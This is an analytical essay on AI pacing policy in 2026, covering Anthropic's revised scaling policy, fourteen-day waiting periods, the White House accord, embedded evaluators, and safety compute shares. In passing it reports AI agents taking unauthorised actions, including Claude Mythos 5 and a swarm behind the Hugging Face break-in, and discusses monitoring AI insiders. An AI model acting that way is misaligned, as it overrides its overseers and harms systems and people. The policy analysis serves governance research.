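In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if necessary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training it until they were.

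Unlike the pause in the letter, Anthropic's had no start date or fixed length, and it bound only one company. Anthropic also meant it as an incentive to work on safety, because the company couldn't train and sell more dangerous models until its researchers had made them safe enough.

The policy always had an exception based on what rivals did. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The company introduced the level 3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were ready in time, so it did not need to pause.

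### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors continued, and that stopping would not help anyone. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic also said that tests for dangerous abilities rarely produced clear results, that governments had done little, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone.

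Kaplan's claim is too strong if each developer adds its own danger, as in Gan's model. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise.

A weaker commitment remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has a lead, it commits to delaying development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. This applies Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to a company, and it doesn't require a developer to delay when its rivals are level with it.

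The new policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it may change. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February, of building an internal system at least as good at finding *jailbreaks* (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026. Outsiders can check a goal like this, but missing it would not have stopped any training. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he liked the openness but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

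Later that year, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. So both companies were willing to stop briefly after an accident, even though no promise required it. Anthropic disclosed its pause only at the start of September, so rivals had little chance to respond while it lasted.

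### The statement against Anthropic

The harshest public criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's first public share sale, which raised a record sum of over $81 billion. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It says Anthropic used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the centre led the effort and the statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

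The signatories disagree about how fast AI development should go. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a halt to the race for superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading figure in e/acc, a movement that wants to accelerate AI development. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its reputation, and the statement makes no proposal about pace. "Quietly" is also an unfair description of the February decision, which Anthropic published and explained to a magazine.

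Amodei defended the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, writing that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he adds, it would stop. This assurance depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to test results that Anthropic had specified in advance.

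### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

By then the company had announced that it had met one of its own danger thresholds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the announcement through three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and a company can meet it in either of two ways:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
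- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of its pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold in the second way, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

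If expected acceleration counts towards the threshold, a company can act before the evidence is complete. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had once identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In August it had estimated the speed-up at less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted version of the same report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

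The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop if it reached a danger threshold without the right safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats from insiders, both people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and jailbreak testing that outperforms its bug bounties, a goal it had achieved five weeks earlier. None of these measures requires it to slow down. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the prospectus, so the accusation that Anthropic acted quietly fits November better than February.

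### The steps of 30 November

In his essay Amodei announced two voluntary steps that affect the pace. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, a policy the company calls an experiment. It has also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay resembles the 2023 promise on a small scale, since training again waits for safeguards, but Anthropic decides for itself what is satisfactory.

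Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. It let the company move staff into security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Unlike that pause, the 14-day wait also limits what the company can do with a new model in-house.

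Amodei proposes that American legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. This initial wait is four to six times as long as the fourteen days he has adopted. The AI Futures Project has suggested going much further and allowing AI research only with models at least nine months old.

### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

A waiting period delays when a new model can start to speed up research on the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

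Research continues during the wait because staff can still use the previous model. They lose only the extra speed the new model would provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research five times as fast as it would be without AI and the new one makes it six times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 300 days' worth of unaided research instead of 360. With the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 10 days, so the wait sets research back by 10 days. If the new model instead made research twice as fast as the old one did, the delay would be 30 days.

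The wait slows development more when it applies to every generation. In the table below, each model makes research twice as fast as the one before, and each successor takes 120 days of research at the first model's speed. For simplicity, training takes no time.

| Day on which each model is ready | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 120 | 180 | 210 | 225 |
| 14-day wait | 120 | 187 | 224 | 246 |
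| 60-day wait | 120 | 210 | 270 | 300 |

Three 60-day waits delay model 5 by 75 days, but would delay it by 180 days if research stopped during each wait. Three 14-day waits delay it by 21 days.

The wait also matters more as progress speeds up. Without it, the last model in the table takes 15 days to build. With a 60-day wait, model 4 is off limits throughout the work on model 5, so researchers have to build model 5 with model 3. If generations became shorter still, researchers would have to use models even further behind the best one. A fixed wait therefore has little effect when development is slow and a larger one during a runaway acceleration, which Amodei wants the wait to prevent.

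### How much time it would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to simulate how waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. As in the example above, the effect is small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock point out that both delays fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing.

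Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for the two earlier milestones. These estimates make the generous assumption that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The table shows both sets of results, and its last column comes from Gould and Bostock.

| Delay to | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
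|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Their agreement is weak confirmation, because both rely on the same family of models. Lifland describes the figures as medians with high uncertainty. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much one assumption can change the forecast. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's judgement about research improves at the same fast rate whether or not the results are easy to measure. ronbodkin instead assumes that AI improves only a sixth as fast at judging whether a good test result will have real value. Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. If new models add less to research than the AI Futures Project assumes, each wait will sacrifice less research progress, though there will be more waits in a longer takeoff.

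Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by even less, only two or three days, and suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than a run in November could have.

A 126-day delay is about as long as the delay Gan's model gives for halving the share of compute used for capability research. On Gan's assumptions, if every company accepted it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to roughly 65 per cent. A 37-day delay would lower it to about 72 per cent, and if one of three equal companies waited and the others ignored it, the fall would be less than one percentage point. Even this may overstate the benefit, because a waiting period most delays the end of takeoff, when models are more dangerous to have around.

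These calculations count only the delay. Safety staff can also use the wait to test a new model before it gets access to the company's research. Testing is risky too, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, but a model that helps train its successor could do harm that is harder to find.

### Objections to the fourteen days

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. He assumes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control and that all progress stops during each wait, and he calls both assumptions optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. The simulations support his view of the second assumption, since progress would continue during the waits.

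Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be right, but he won't have Anthropic adopt it alone. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This is persuasive only if Anthropic's delay postpones the catastrophe, instead of letting a rival cause it on the same date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the "Race to the Top", Amodei's name for the strategy behind the steps. Under this strategy, Anthropic is meant to show that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers is meant to push other companies to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is starting two races, one to superintelligence and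 one to better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also argues that Anthropic doesn't need to be in front, since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place.

The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland objects that Amodei seems to expect a slowdown within the United States to make the risk very small. The group thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowing, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.

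### The case for a small step

Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from being used immediately to build the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. To keep to a waiting period, a company has to decide when training ends, keep a new model away from some projects but not others, and separate capability research from safety research. It is better to discover problems with these steps during a 14-day wait than when a law first requires 90 days.

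The practice is worth more if outsiders can check it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a way to do this. The developer sends an auditor a *hash*, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model, and the wait begins when the auditor receives it. Until the wait is over, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90.

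A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing small improvements and saying that none of them advanced the frontier. annawang would therefore compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up until they trigger a new wait. Training could continue throughout, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let better methods pile up unused. METR's evaluators already work with Anthropic and might be able to serve as the auditor.

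It is harder to predict whether rivals will follow. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in them. Anthropic's 2023 policy did spread, with OpenAI publishing a similar framework three months later and Google DeepMind following in May 2024. But so did its exceptions: Anthropic said it might relax its safeguards if a rival acted recklessly, and six months later, in April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar clause. Fourteen days could likewise become the industry's standard wait rather than a starting point.

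Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who signed the November statement, proposes a bolder trial in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). A leading company would stop its capability research on terms it sets itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody joined. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Anthropic could apply the same idea to its waiting period by holding one new model back for 60 days and returning to 14 if no rival did the same. The extra 46 days would set its research back about eight days if the new model were a fifth faster than the old one, as in the example above, and 23 days if it were twice as fast.

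## The 2026 calls for companies to slow together

Nearly six months before it announced its fourteen-day wait, Anthropic called for a slowdown that would also bind its rivals. *When AI Builds Itself*, a report its research institute published on 4 June 2026, warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from less than 10 per cent before early 2025. The report also cited METR's finding that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate was doubling about every four months. It had grown from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours.

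The institute wanted leading developers to slow down or pause together, so that alignment research and public institutions could catch up. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the institute set two conditions. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to act on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had slowed down. Anthropic was vague about how far it would itself slow down, and five days later it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

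The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because its evidence was about people programming faster with AI's help, not AI improving itself. METR's November assessment weakens this objection. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, although people were still directing the research.

OpenAI was more reserved at first. In a policy paper published two days before Anthropic's report, it said it saw only early signs of recursive self-improvement and argued that elected governments should set the pace of AI development. Eight weeks later it endorsed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Anthropic. The letter appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

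The letter asks the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down, in case people need them later, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped it would establish "common knowledge" that companies might have to coordinate. This would help if the race is a stag hunt, in which a company holds back only if it thinks its rivals probably will too. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that a slowdown had to be international and that a badly designed one could make things worse.

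By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further than the letter. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

### Amodei's three steps

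Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's efforts to find flaws in its alignment methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also asked every frontier company to act as if the break-in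 had happened to it, since milder incidents had occurred across the industry.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like that of an employee. These *embedded evaluators* check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the processes that train them.
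2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would slow AI development directly. The first would let a company prove that it was keeping to a limit. Anthropic committed to that step immediately, and Amodei wanted governments to require the other companies to take it too.

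Altman and Musk supported the essay on the day it appeared, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman went further than Musk, committing OpenAI to the same first step, while Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details still needed work. Two days later, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. The code governs how models behave and does not address the pace of development. Two of the leading companies had promised to let evaluators in, but neither had accepted a limit on how fast it could develop AI.

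### Whether the leaders gain

Many critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to slow its rivals. It had confidentially filed to go public three days before its June report and a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while in a strong position. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

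In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. In Karpf's view, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and the company will revise any part that gets in its way. Anthropic already lets outsiders test and audit its models, so a rule requiring all companies to do so would burden its rivals more. Karpf would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for harm.

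Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain by profit alone. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company said a related government ban would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose money over a principle, but not that it would give up its place among the leading AI developers.

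The support from rivals also counts against the simplest version of the charge, that a joint slowdown would merely preserve Anthropic's lead. If that were true, OpenAI and Musk's xAI would have reason to oppose a slowdown. Schulman and Sutskever signed the July letter although their companies are much smaller. Still, a slowdown could protect all the leading companies from newcomers, so the leading companies' support doesn't prove that it would serve the public.

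A company's hope of gaining from a slowdown is not evidence that the danger is invented. In Gan's model, a common rule benefits all three companies by making catastrophe less likely. But that rule ignores what customers lose, so even if companies are right that they need a speed limit, they may not be the ones who should set it.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

Competition law is the main reason some forms of coordination are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". In the United States the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to delay better products limit what customers can buy, much as a cartel does when its members cut output.

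Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that making an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

Competition law still allows a company to slow down on its own, even in response to a rival's slowdown, as long as the two have no agreement. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of slowdown. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all, and Congress can exempt an agreement from competition law. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, companies that joined a government-approved voluntary agreement had a defence against competition suits. Officials used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during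 the pandemic.

Money is another obstacle. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors who have bet on speed will not let companies slow down, citing an estimate that Anthropic signed computing contracts worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. This conclusion is too strong, because a company can use the computing power it has contracted for to serve customers or study safety. But it must earn enough to pay for that computing power, which is harder if a rival has a better model. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it still had investors' expectations to meet.

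Companies also have trouble checking one another. Training takes place inside private data centres, and outsiders can rarely detect a better algorithm, so a company could announce a slowdown and carry on in secret. Anthropic conceded in its June report that limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, though it pointed to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as evidence that rivals can inspect each other.

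Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem. If companies had a legal speed limit, an evaluator could tell other companies whether a competitor was keeping to it without revealing that competitor's trade secrets. This would also reduce the legal risk of competitors exchanging sensitive information.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at the company, while one paid the full amount would depend on the same investors as the company. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which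 failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR's autumn assessment supports part of this criticism, because the team was small and couldn't make Anthropic publish the evidence, much of which the company redacted. But METR did contradict Anthropic by publishing a higher estimate of the company's acceleration than Anthropic had given in August.

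Public funding is one possible remedy for the pay problem. Another is the fee system used in US bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, pays its examiners from fees it charges the banks. The banks cannot withdraw the money or dismiss the examiners, because the agency's powers come from law.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

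The US government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The accord's name comes from an order Trump signed the same day that told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

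The text fits on a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
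2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with the companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

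The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that it therefore leaves the race unchanged. In his model, the safety gain needed to persuade a company to accept another month of delay depends on the number of companies, their impatience and the contest for the prize, and audits affect none of these.

Audits can still make development safer, as Gan says, but his equations also show that companies could undo most of the improvement by speeding up. Suppose the four layers cut the hazard by a fifth at every stage. If nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67 per cent. But a month's delay would then remove only 0.066 of cumulative hazard, less than the 0.083 that the three companies require, so each would have a reason to speed up. If all three put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows, the chance of catastrophe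 would rise back to 74 per cent, whereas a speed limit would keep it at 67 per cent.

Real companies may not respond so strongly, and the accord could also make a limit easier to introduce. A rule on how companies use new models would need internal monitoring, people to check that monitoring and an outsider who can confirm the result. The accord calls for all of these, and the regular meetings bring together the companies that a common rule would have to bind. But the companies could not use those meetings to agree on a speed limit without legal risk, because the president's approval doesn't exempt them from competition law.

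The signatories and the White House disagree about whether more should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, celebrated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the administration shares his view, the accord could make legislation less likely by giving officials a reason to think the problem is already being handled. Three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had also rejected calls for the third of Amodei's steps, working with China on AI safety.

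### Who can refuse

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a smaller first step that any company can take without its rivals' agreement. They argue that people lose control of AI by delegating one decision after another until nobody is in a position to say no. In their view, a person has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and would lose something if they failed to act.

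They want every company that builds AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A proper answer would name a person, a date and a number that outsiders can measure. It would also describe a stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has used or tested one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather a company say it has never stopped anything than describe its procedures.

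The accord only partly answers the second question. An outside auditor who disagrees can report to the board's committee, but the company keeps the power to stop. The first question also covers whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors carried on. It might not, because Anthropic's current policy commits it to a delay only while it is ahead.

Publishing such answers would put a company at little disadvantage in the race, because the answers would disclose how the company makes decisions, not how it builds models. Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave two stronger measures for later, first a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a system and then a law. They examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to halt the production line. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.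 Bank supervision started by agreement among banks before it became law.

This is the best historical support for treating a voluntary step as a beginning, and it qualifies Karpf's claim that monitoring fails without government backing. But the list includes only safeguards that became established, so it can't be used to estimate how many voluntary first steps led nowhere. Disclosure alone also would not slow a race, which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge by not asking anyone to slow down.

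One of their proposals would have each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a company builds a new model every 60 days but needs 90 days to check each one, and checks them one at a time, its backlog grows by 30 days with every model. A shared rule could then require companies to finish checking one model before they use it to build the next.

Companies would first have to agree on what to measure. In December OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but they disagreed about how to measure the improvement and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026).

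## Raising the share of spending that goes to safety research

A company can spend more on safety without agreeing with anyone else on how fast to develop AI. It keeps developing more capable models but moves some of its money, staff or chips into safety research, such as testing or *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. This avoids the main objections to a pause, because the company doesn't fall behind its rivals, customers keep getting better models, and competition law doesn't prevent it. How much this improves safety depends on what the extra spending achieves and how rivals respond.

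### A fifth, a third or a quarter

The best-known promise came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. Read literally, the pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, which would become a smaller share as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the share would fall to 10 per cent after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. Some readers instead took the pledge to mean about a fifth of all the compute OpenAI expected to have over the four years.

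OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that it never received close to the share OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had published no schedule for providing the compute, and nobody outside the company could check whether it did.

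In the same month, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers wrote in *Science* that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Their proposal is broader than OpenAI's pledge because it covers ethical use as well as alignment, and because it applies to budgets, which include salaries as well as chips.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes that companies commit 25 per cent of compute to safety by the time a model is capable enough to score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached 169.

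ptd takes both numbers from a comparison with nuclear power. Safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 per cent of what a nuclear plant costs to build, so ptd chose 25. For the score, ptd compares the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, which did about $700 billion of damage, with what was arguably the worst AI attack so far. That was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3 billion to $6 billion when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, because five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. On that assumption, an AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl after another 34 to 39 points, at a score between 203 and 208.

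ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The comparison also has a problem that better data would not fix. The nuclear figure is what it costs to build protections that engineers already understand, such as containment vessels and backup cooling. Nobody yet knows what it takes to control an AI that surpasses human experts, so the right share could be far from 25 per cent in either direction.

The trigger would also come very late, since the AI Futures Project's model puts Top-Expert-Dominating AI at a score of about 210. ptd concedes that a 25 per cent share at that point "seems like a bad joke" compared with plans that would cap capability research. The defence is that companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent for stronger measures.

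### What companies spend now

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, where safety work took about 6 per cent of AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the share that Bengio and Hinton asked for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things the public could track, including how a company allocates its compute.

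The estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the figure doesn't measure the whole effort. For example, a team that studies why a model lied may need many people but little compute.

Safety's share of all compute is smaller still. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users rather than paying customers. If research took two thirds of the total, safety took about 4 per cent. That would have been roughly $220 million of the $5.56 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean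 (2026) use similar proportions in an invented company's accounts, with 64 per cent of compute in capability research and 4 per cent in other research.

Spending a third on safety research would be a large increase. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. A third of that training spending alone would be nearly $1.4 billion.

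Publications are a weaker guide to spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of papers and blog posts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into safety and other work. Companies have commercial reasons to keep better training methods secret and fewer reasons to hide safety results, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their spending. Lifland (2026) calls for companies to report their use of compute regularly and for outside auditors to check the reports, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

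### What a larger share buys

Gan's takeoff model includes a rule for how fast a company learns about safety. Half of its usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety, which is normally 5 per cent:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

If a company quadruples the share to 20 per cent, the speed is ½ + 1, or 1.5 times the usual rate, because the square root of 4 is 2. The table applies Gan's equations to an 18-month takeoff period in which companies take the extra compute from customers and keep capability research at 50 per cent.

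| Safety share of compute | Speed of safety learning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 65% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 51% |
| 25% | 1.62 | 46% |
| 33% | 1.79 | 39% |

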